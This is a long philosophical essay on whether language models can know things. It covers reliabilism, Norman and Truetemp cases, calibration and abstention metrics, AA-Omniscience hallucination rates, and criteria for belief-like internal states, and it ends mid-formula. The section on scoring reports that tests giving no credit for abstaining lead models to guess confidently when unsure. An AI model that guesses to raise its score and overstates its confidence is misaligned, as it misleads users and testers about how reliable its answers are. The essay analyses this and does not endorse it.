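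Usually nobody can be certain that a shortcut will keep working. Hospitals change their markers, and the developers may not know that the system depends on them. Evidence about why a system gives its answers therefore helps predict its future errors, and a reliabilist should want that evidence as much as Vandenburgh does. They would disagree only about a system whose shortcut never fails in practice but could easily have failed. Vandenburgh denies that such a system gives its users knowledge, and compares relying on it to trusting someone who assumes that whoever holds a job belongs to the social group most likely to hold it. A reliabilist can answer that such a person would be wrong far more often than the system.

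Vandenburgh argues on moral grounds that people can reasonably object when an algorithm bases decisions about them on the wrong features. A patient might have grounds for complaint if a hospital chose the correct treatment because of a side marker, whether or not the hospital knew the diagnosis.

### Modal conditions and statistical practice

Safety and sensitivity are *modal* conditions, meaning they concern what would or could have happened. Grote and colleagues welcome attempts to connect these conditions with machine learning, but ask how far the conditions are compatible with good statistical practice. They cite Mayo-Wilson's *Epistemic Closure in Science* (2018).

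*Closure* is the principle that if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, you also know Q, as Alspector-Kelly explains in *Epistemic Closure*. Requiring sensitivity for knowledge conflicts with this principle. The visitor's belief that the animal is a zebra is sensitive, because if it weren't a zebra, it would probably be some other animal that looks different. The belief that it isn't a painted mule follows from this but is not sensitive. Under the sensitivity requirement, the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but not that it isn't a painted mule.

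Mayo-Wilson argues that theories of knowledge widely accepted in the sciences violate closure too. For example, Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson note in *Evidence in Classical Statistics* that naive use of standard methods can commit a researcher to saying that data are evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but not that it causes some disease. This could happen because a study that looks only for lung cancer would probably detect an effect on lung cancer but miss most other diseases, so it is a poor test of the more general claim. The objection applies most directly to sensitivity and similar conditions, but Vandenburgh relies on safety, which many philosophers prefer partly because it handles cases like the painted mule better.

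Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson also find a close parallel between sensitivity and the *power* of a statistical test, which is the probability that it will reject a hypothesis when a given alternative is true. Suppose an urn is one of two types:

| Type of urn | Ruby balls | Scarlet balls | Black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 0 | 49 | 51 |

A researcher plans to draw one ball, and to conclude that the urn is type B if the ball is black and type R otherwise. This is a poor test because, if the urn is type B, the researcher will wrongly conclude that it is type R 49% of the time. But if the ball is ruby, the urn must be type R, so a poor test can still give conclusive evidence on a particular occasion.

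Nozick described a similar case in which a grandmother sees that her grandson is alive and well. If he had died, she would not have heard and would still have believed he was alive, so her belief is not sensitive, but she clearly knows he is alive. Nozick responded by asking only whether she would have held the belief *on the same basis*. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos made a comparable change in statistics by assessing a test in light of the data researchers actually obtained.

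A success rate measures how reliable a model's procedure is overall, so a low rate does not show that a particular answer isn't knowledge. A model that is right about only half of all obscure facts may still have an excellent basis for one of its answers, such as an official document that it has just read correctly.

Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson treat these parallels as a reason for philosophers and statisticians to learn from each other. But most Bayesian statisticians hold that the strength of evidence depends on the data researchers observed, not on data they might have observed instead, which leaves little room for modal conditions. A strict version of safety also faces a difficulty within standard statistics, because a test with a 5% error rate could easily have misled the researchers who used it. If knowledge required that no nearby situation contain such an error, many well-supported scientific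 results would not be knowledge, and neither would a tester's conclusion that a system's success rate lies within the limits on its certificate.

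## Whether the system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A belief can come from a reliable process, depend on the right features and be safe, even if the believer is unaware of any of this. Many internalists deny that such a belief is knowledge. If they are right, the sixth premise of the certification argument fails even for a system that takes no shortcuts, unless the system has some grasp of how reliable it is.

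### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour's clairvoyant Norman is the last of four cases. The people in the other three also have reliable powers, but each has evidence against the belief or the power behind it. One of them, Samantha, believes that the President is in New York City despite news reports and apparently live television pictures that place the President in Washington. A reliabilist can say that Samantha's belief is unjustified because of this contrary evidence. BonJour therefore gave Norman no evidence either way. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* recounts that BonJour still thought it would be "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" for Norman to accept the belief.

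BonJour supported this verdict with a dilemma. If Norman believes that clairvoyance produced his thought about the President, he has nothing to support that belief. If he doesn't believe this, the thought is only a hunch from his own point of view, and a sensible person does not treat a hunch as settling where someone is.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example of Truetemp avoids some readers' objection to Norman, that nobody is clairvoyant. A surgeon has implanted a device in Truetemp's brain that senses the temperature and produces accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp knows nothing about the device, is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, because having correct information is not the same as knowing that the information is correct.

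In both cases, someone else could have good reason to trust the belief. The surgeon knows how accurate the device is, and an observer who had checked Norman's past hunches could sensibly rely on the next one. BonJour granted this but saw no reason why it should justify Norman's belief. A good reliability test puts the testers in the surgeon's position, but the system that prints "Canberra" may still be in Truetemp's.

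### Externalist replies

Goldman had another answer to Norman besides the list of approved processes. The 1979 theory counts a belief as justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give the belief up. Goldman later argued that Norman did have one, because Norman could have reflected that people do not seem to have such powers and that nothing had ever confirmed this one, and would then have dropped the belief. Checking a thermometer would not have led Truetemp to drop his belief, because the reading would have matched it. So this reply requires the believer to reflect on the source of a belief, which is close to what internalists wanted.

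*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several recent reliabilist replies fail, and proposes that "higher-order defeat" removes the justification these beliefs would otherwise have. The defeat concerns how the belief arose, not whether the President is in New York City. The paper explains this defeat in terms of proper function. Roughly, a properly working mind would not simply accept a belief that appears from nowhere. It is unclear how this would apply to a language model. If a model's proper function is whatever its developers intended, then failing to flag a doubtful answer is a malfunction in a model designed to flag such answers, but not in one designed to answer everything.

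Another reply questions how BonJour describes the cases. *Internalism and Irrationality* argues that the objection wrongly assumes we can easily separate a believer's subjective perspective from their psychological processes. Trusting a reliable but unfamiliar power seems irrational partly because we imagine suddenly having it ourselves. If Norman had grown up with clairvoyance and had always acted on it, what it showed him might seem as ordinary to him as what he sees.

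An externalist can also accept that Norman and Truetemp know. Small children and dogs know where their food is without having any view about whether their eyes are reliable, and many people would find it strange to deny this.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. For Sosa, a belief is *apt* if it is true because of the believer's competence, just as an archer's shot is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. *Animal knowledge* is apt belief. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to have a well-founded view that the belief is apt. Norman and Truetemp might have animal knowledge, but they lack reflective knowledge.

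Sosa later added the example of a hunter, who needs skill in choosing shots as well as in making them. If an expert hunter fires at a distant animal against all good judgment and hits it through skill, the shot is apt but badly chosen. Likewise, a system may have some competence on a subject and still answer questions that it should have declined.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) applies Sosa's distinction to language models and argues that they increasingly meet reliabilist standards and have something resembling animal knowledge. But they lack reflective knowledge, Hila argues, because they have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded. Hila compares two people who accept that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, exist. One defers to the reliability of the proof, and the other follows its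 steps. On Hila's view, language models lack the second person's understanding. Hila describes them as "reliable transmission mechanisms" for information that people have already reasoned about, so they repeat inaccuracies in their training data. Hila also argues that they can't evaluate evidence about the world for themselves, and takes their false but plausible statements as a sign of this.

Hila's own account of human knowledge makes the contrast between people and models less sharp. Hila accepts that most of what a person believes came from textbooks, teachers and institutions, and that a structural engineer uses many equations without deriving them. But Hila holds that when people can't assess the reasons for a belief, they have a duty to assess the reliability of its source. The difference between people and models then depends largely on whether a model can assess how far to trust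 each piece of its own information. Hila's claim that models only transmit established information was also easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* appears alongside tests in which models work on research-level physics problems and can run code, which lets them check some of their results by calculation.

There is also a tension in Hila's position, which holds both that only internalist justification produces knowledge and that language models have a kind of animal knowledge. If animal knowledge is knowledge, a reliability test might establish that a model has it. If it isn't, such a test could not certify most human perception as knowledge either.

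### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Testers can't directly observe whether a system has a well-founded view of its own reliability, but they can measure three related abilities. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. It *discriminates* well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It *abstains* well if it declines the questions it would have answered wrongly and answers the rest.

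To measure calibration, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |rₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, rₖ is the share of those that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

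Suppose three systems take the capitals test, and each answers 196 of the 200 questions correctly.

| System | Confidence it states | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% for every right answer, 50% for every wrong one | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C | 100% for 190 right answers, 60% for the other ten, of which six are right | 0 | 0.98 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It could get this result by printing its overall accuracy beside every answer. System B's percentages separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who took them literally would trust the system far too little.

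The differences matter when the systems abstain. If each system withholds answers below 70% confidence, A still gives all four of its wrong answers. B gives no answers, although a 55% cutoff would have removed exactly its four wrong ones. C gives 190 answers, all of them right. Testers therefore report both the share of questions a system answers and the share of those answers that are right.

### Why training and scoring reward guessing

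Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. Suppose a model taking a test on 200 capitals is certain of 180 and has two equally likely candidates for each of the other 20. If it abstains on those 20, it scores 90%. If it guesses, it will score about 95%. Developers who choose between versions by score will keep the one that guesses.

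The same paper explains why false statements arise even before this stage. A model is first trained to produce text like the text it has seen. It can learn the patterns of English spelling, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but a test that gives no credit for that answer discourages it.

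A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if p > λ / (1 + λ). With no penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making. To make a model answer only when its probability of being right exceeds t, testers should set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it and testers can check whether it does.

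Later training can also damage a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after further training, which included learning from human ratings. OpenAI measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option, not as a percentage it stated in words.

### What AA-Omniscience counts as hallucination

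*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that does not penalize abstaining. Its 6,000 questions came from authoritative academic and industry sources and covered 42 topics in six domains: business; the humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. The current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so exposure to the public questions has probably not inflated the results much.

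The test reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and a *hallucination rate*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator of this fraction leaves out correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of all its answers are wrong. A wrong answer need not be a guess, though Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every run, producing consistent errors like those Tan and colleagues studied.

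The hallucination rate also falls when a model refuses at random. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 70% right. All of its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it then refuses half of the questions at random, it gets 35% right and 15% wrong, and leaves 50% unanswered. Its hallucination rate drops to 15/65, or 23%, although it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

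Leading models differ greatly on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort settings, and the Google models at "high".

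### The share of given answers that are true

Accuracy and the hallucination rate together determine a more useful figure. Let a be accuracy and h the hallucination rate. Out of every 100 questions, a model answers 100a correctly and fails on 100(1 − a). It answers a share h of those failures wrongly, which makes 100h(1 − a) wrong answers. Leaving partial answers aside, the share of its given answers that are true is

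a / (a + h(1 − a))

If two models both have 50% accuracy, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%, then 63% of the first model's answers are true (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.295)), compared with 96% of the second's (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02)). Refusing questions at random does not raise the share of answers that are true. In the earlier example, that share stays at 70% because right and wrong answers fall in the same proportion.

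Real models differ in accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a missing figure can be calculated from the other two. In this table, "about" marks figures calculated this way.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 87% |
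| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 96% |

GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so its accuracy is between about 65% and 79%, and between about 76% and 86% of its answers are true. About 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to these difficult questions are false, but someone who mistook its hallucination rate for the share of its answers that are false would think most of them were.

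The share of given answers that are true is the reliability that matters for the certification argument, because reliabilists judge a process by the beliefs it produces. A person who says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Kiribati has not formed a false belief, and the admission is no reason to doubt that they know the capital of Australia. Accuracy counts the admission as a failure because it measures how much a system can answer.

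If a process must be right 95% of the time to produce knowledge, only Gemini 4 Argon reaches the threshold on these questions, although it answers the fewest correctly. The other three models would know nothing about the subjects tested, however many right answers they gave. A reliabilist can avoid this odd result by treating confident and hesitant answers as products of different processes. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, may be right far more than 95% of the time when it is very confident. If a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, testers could use it to narrow the process without looking at the answer key, since the system reports its confidence before anyone marks the answer.

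A system can also raise the share by declining everything except the easiest questions. This doesn't help a pupil who needs the other answers, so testers should report both the share and how many questions the system answered. The net score is a compromise, but its standard is fairly low. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, so by the formula for penalties, a system gains on average by giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right.

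### Stated confidence and unfamiliar subjects

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is usually some guide to whether its answer is right. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers introduced SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, and found that models were right more often when they stated higher confidence. Larger models were better calibrated, but every model they tested overstated its confidence.

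It is less certain that this ability carries over to new subjects. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models could partly do this for kinds of question they had not been trained on, but their predictions were less well calibrated there. The consistency measure that Wu and colleagues tested also worked much better on SimpleQA than on high school statistics.

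Results on AA-Omniscience have improved quickly. When it launched in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best net score is now 67 out of 100, on a harder set of questions. An earlier edition of the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, still described "persistent factuality and calibration weaknesses" in leading models. It also reported that models from three laboratories led across the six domains, and advised people to choose a model for the subject they need. A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge in law may not do so in medicine.

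A model's hallucination rate can depend on its effort setting as well as the subject. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, possibly because longer reasoning leads it to settle on an answer that it would otherwise have withheld. A rate measured at one setting therefore does not describe the other.

Calibration is itself a success rate, so measuring it raises all the difficulties of the earlier premises. Testers have to say which questions they measured it on, and they need many answers at each level of confidence. For example, a well-calibrated system that gives 100 answers with 99% confidence will make one mistake on average, but three would not be very surprising.

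### Does good calibration answer Norman's critics?

Suppose each of Norman's hunches now also comes with a feeling of confidence. Hunches with a strong feeling are right 99% of the time, and those with a weak one are right 60% of the time, but Norman has no evidence of this. One day he has a strong feeling of confidence in a hunch that the President is in New York City.

BonJour's dilemma applies to the feeling just as it did to the hunch. Norman has no reason to think that strong feelings go with true hunches, so relying on them seems no more responsible than relying on the hunches alone. The second reliable process makes Norman more useful to anyone who knows about both powers, but it doesn't give him a reason to trust his hunches. A third process that monitored the second wouldn't give him one either. If internalists object to this lack of a reason, no calibration score can satisfy them.

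People face the same difficulty. Someone who feels sure that Canberra is Australia's capital may trust the feeling because it has usually been right, but they know this only from memory, and the reliability of memory is part of what is in question. Sosa accepts that reflection cannot escape this problem, but holds that judging how reliable one's own beliefs are is another exercise of competence, which improves a person's epistemic position without needing a further judgment to support it. A system that declines the questions it would likely get wrong seems to have at least one part of this competence, the hunter's skill in choosing shots.

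An internalist can reply that people usually have more than a feeling. A person may remember reading about Canberra in an atlas, know that publishers check atlases, and recall that many people wrongly say Sydney. These reasons support each other, and the person can revise the belief if one of them fails. A language model can produce the same sentences, but it might add them after reaching its answer in some other way. Testers could check by discrediting one of these reasons. If a model cites a document as the reason for its answer, its confidence should fall when testers tell it that the document is a forgery.

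Testers can also give a system the evidence of reliability that Norman lacked, by telling it its own test results. Norman would be in a much better position if he learned that 980 of his last 1,000 hunches had been right. Someone else would have to check them, because grading one's own answers leads to the bootstrapping problem. In the capitals test, the developer could add to the system's instructions that it was right about every country whose capital is its largest city, but only 90% of the others. A system that used this information would be less confident about Australia than about France, and would regain confidence after finding Canberra in an official source. If it responded this way to many such reports, including some that testers had altered, the internalist could no longer object that it had no evidence of its reliability, and would have to argue instead that it doesn't really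 hold the evidence, or the answer, as a belief.

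## Whether the system has beliefs that could count as knowledge

A good thermometer is reliable, but it does not know the temperature, because it has no beliefs. Armstrong compared knowledge to a thermometer's reading to show how a belief can match the facts, but he was not attributing beliefs to thermometers. Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* describes the standard conception of knowledge as one on which knowing always involves believing. The certification argument therefore assumes that a system's answers express beliefs, or something that plays the same role. If that premise is false, a language model could name every capital correctly, for the right reasons and with well-judged confidence, and still, like the thermometer, know nothing.

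### What a thermometer lacks

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a belief. Interpretationists attribute beliefs based on behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what the system does.

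A thermometer is a poor candidate for belief on both accounts. We can predict its readings from the fact that mercury expands when it warms up, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The height of the mercury represents the temperature, but it can't combine with other information the way a person's belief can. A person who believes it is 30 degrees may leave a coat at home, doubt a forecast of snow, and give up the belief after noticing that the thermometer hangs beside an oven.

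### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, granted that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they defined by a set of abilities. They contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, which they linked to the structured models of the world that cognitive scientists study. A language model might gain some worldly knowledge if its tasks required it. For example, a model can complete "The capital of Australia is" by associating words, but something like a map would help it plan a journey through five Australian cities.

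L. A. Paul's *Knowledge in Animals and Machines*, from January 2026, defines instrumental belief as well as instrumental knowledge, and lets reliable success in a context serve as the justification. Following the pattern of justified true belief, a system would have instrumental knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital if:

1. it has the instrumental belief that Canberra is the capital,
2. Canberra is in fact the capital, and
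3. it succeeds reliably in the context in question.

The third condition is close to process reliabilism, and the word "context" again raises the problem of choosing a range of cases. For example, a model could have instrumental knowledge of capitals when pupils ask in English but not when they ask in Arabic. Paul also adds a caveat about how reliable present systems are, so the definition alone does not imply that any of them has such knowledge.

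The usefulness of "instrumental knowledge" as a concept depends on what an instrumental belief is. If it is only a state that produces success at some task, a thermometer has one, and "instrumental knowledge" is little more than a new name for reliability. If the state must also combine with other information and serve many tasks, the definition excludes thermometers, but testers then need evidence beyond correct answers.

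Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole approach in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to an earlier paper by Yildirim and Paul. They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. Making and using a map takes knowledge, but the map does not know the way home. In their view, language models perform people's tasks and have none of their own, so only the people who make and use them know anything.

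Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction alone can't give anyone an understanding of causes. Suppose you see lights on a wall that repeat green, yellow, red. You may learn to predict the next color without any idea that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Human children learn about causes by acting and seeing what happens. Goddu and colleagues conclude that guessing what comes next, "no matter how robust", is a different ability from understanding causes.

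The argument about causes is weaker for the facts discussed here. A pupil can know that Canberra is Australia's capital without understanding what made it the capital. The argument is also weaker for models that run code, see the result and try again, as many now do, than for models that only predict text. The argument about tools doesn't depend on what the model can do, but it works only if there is a reason why a tool can't also know things. A clerk who answers the public's questions performs someone else's task and still knows the answers. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the clerk also has a life and goals outside the job, but they would then need to explain why knowing a capital city depends on having goals.

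### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue by contrast that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands the question when asked for the capital of France and correctly answers "Paris". They then add principles that link one mental feature to another. They hold that anything that reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly knows things about that subject, and that it believes whatever it knows. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals.

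The certification argument needs the premise that the system has beliefs, which is a conclusion in Cappelen and Dever's argument. They consider the links in their argument reasonable steps that only strong contrary evidence should overturn, and do not claim that they hold by definition.

Someone who doubts that ChatGPT believes anything will probably also doubt that it *understands* and *answers*, rather than printing suitable words. This person would say that the opening observation assumes what Cappelen and Dever want to prove. Cappelen and Dever reply that we work out what other people think from similar observations, without brain scans or a theory of the mind, and see no reason to demand more for language models.

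People credited the early chatbot ELIZA with understanding because of superficial cues in its replies. Cappelen and Dever point out that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent conversation would not show that the impression was correct, since better performance might just strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression is weak evidence. A reliability test does not depend on anyone's impression, but it supports only the claim that the system reliably gives correct answers, and whether that amounts to knowledge is still disputed.

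Cappelen and Dever also consider what could justify a model's beliefs. ChatGPT can say that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, but it is unclear what evidence it has for this. They think it is too simple to say that the model relies on testimony in its training data, because a model doesn't understand English when training starts, and nobody can learn from testimony in a language they don't understand. Models also know things that were not in their training data and reject things that were.

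They suggest instead, as a toy model, that ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that this inclination is evidence. A fluent speaker's feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical is evidence about grammar because it comes from long exposure to the language. A model's inclination to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" similarly comes from long training on text that people wrote about the world.

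Equating belief with an inclination to say something ties belief too closely to speech. A model writing a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia is inclined to say so within the story, but presumably doesn't believe it. Ahmad and colleagues' experiments also showed that a model can contain information about which claims are true even when its answers don't reflect that information. If belief were just an inclination to say something, this information would have nothing to do with the model's beliefs.

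### Arguments that explain the behavior away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue, more modestly, that if something behaves as if it has a mind, we should provisionally treat it as having one unless we have a special reason not to. They then examine two common ways of giving such a reason.

The *robustness strategy* uses a model's failures as evidence about what explains its successes. A model with some ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so failing at one of them makes the ability a less likely explanation. For example, a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorized the answers to that teacher's tests.

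Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but say it is rarely conclusive, because a failure can have other causes. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People have characteristic failures too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

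The *etiological strategy* gives a rival account of where the behavior comes from. In its most familiar version, a language model only predicts the next word, so it doesn't need beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but people form many true beliefs because such beliefs helped their ancestors do so. Keeping track of what is true may similarly help a model predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also deny that a simple training objective implies a lack of cognition.

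The etiological strategy can still succeed when someone identifies a specific rival cause and shows that it produces the system's output. DeGrave and colleagues did this for the Covid detectors by editing the side markers on X-rays. "It only predicts text" does not identify such a cause, because it leaves open what happens inside the model when it predicts "Canberra".

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, provided that doing so assumes little about the nature of minds. They advise much more caution about attributing consciousness. They answer some objections to machine belief but offer little positive evidence for it beyond the models' behavior.

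### Four criteria for belief-like states

Positive evidence could come from inside the models. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- *Accuracy*: what testers read off the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should be expected to get things right.
- *Coherence*: the state respects logic and probability, and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
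- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets the criteria, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because they want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds, and true beliefs do that. They also draw on Donald Davidson's work on interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can identify mistakes only later. Accuracy also sets beliefs apart from other states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same criteria to the way language models represent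 emotions and finds no counterpart to accuracy, since an emotion is neither true nor false.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Their data included statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had relied on something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in the negated statements.

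The statements in any set of settled facts share many properties besides truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. To distinguish truth from one of these properties, testers need statements that have one but not the other. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is useful because it is false but many people believe it.

Coherence can be stated precisely. Suppose a probe reads the model's degree of belief in a statement A as P(A). Then it should find that

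P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If the probe reads 0.95 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it should read about 0.05 for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", and no more than 0.95 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Lima is the capital of Peru". Testers can check this even when they don't know the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But many things besides belief are coherent. The sentences that are true in a consistent novel also obey the rules of logic, so a probe trained only for coherence might find those instead.

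The evidence on uniformity was mixed in 2024. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a model's activations could mark truth differently for closely related statements, such as sentences about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein called this weak evidence against uniformity and noted that better methods might find a common pattern.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers can change the state and see how the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on that state. Marks and Tegmark made edits of this sort and checked whether the model's true-or-false judgments changed. Such tests are harder for belief than for grammar. Changing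 a noun from plural to singular should change the verb that follows, but the effect of changing a belief also depends on the system's goals.

### How later results compare

Ahmad and colleagues' work on eight languages bears on three of the criteria. Their probe did well on accuracy, even in languages other than English. The models' answers improved when the researchers aligned other languages' activations with the English ones, which suggests that models represent truth in similar but not identical ways in different languages. The improvement is also evidence of use, but only weakly, because the alignment may have changed much more than the representation of truth.

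Llama-3B's answers in Arabic were little better than guesses, although the probe could still distinguish true claims from false ones. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the internal state that the probe read is a poor candidate for a belief, however accurate the probe, because the model apparently made little use of that state when answering.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence from Freedman and Toni that the probabilities models report for their claims are incoherent, meaning that they break basic rules of probability. People also break these rules but are still thought to have beliefs. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged it more likely that a woman was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

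Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking for internal representations can settle whether a system has beliefs. They argue that finding one is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a mental state. Linguists, for instance, did not have to find complex grammatical rules in anyone's brain before concluding that speakers follow them. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many theories of belief do not require internal representations, so a model that fails their criteria could still have beliefs by an interpretationist's standards. They examined models' internals because, in 2024, models did little except output text and had no use for the money that experimenters offer people to bet on their beliefs.

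### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Behavioral tests are more informative now that models take many more kinds of action. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) applies the criterion of use by comparing a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. Smolin and Wilder built on this work by asking whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict many different responses.

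Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. They judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the model received 16 separate prompts: one for a probability, two for a choice among five categories, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

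Twelve of the decisions came with instructions about when to say yes. Some offered a bet that wins r points if the event occurs and loses one point if it does not. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when

p × r − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1 / (r + 1)

A bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%. Other prompts stated the 20% threshold directly, or stated that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that has a stable belief and follows its instructions should make the same decision in all three versions.

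Smolin and Wilder represent the degree of belief by z, a number between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability of a yes is given by

logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(z)

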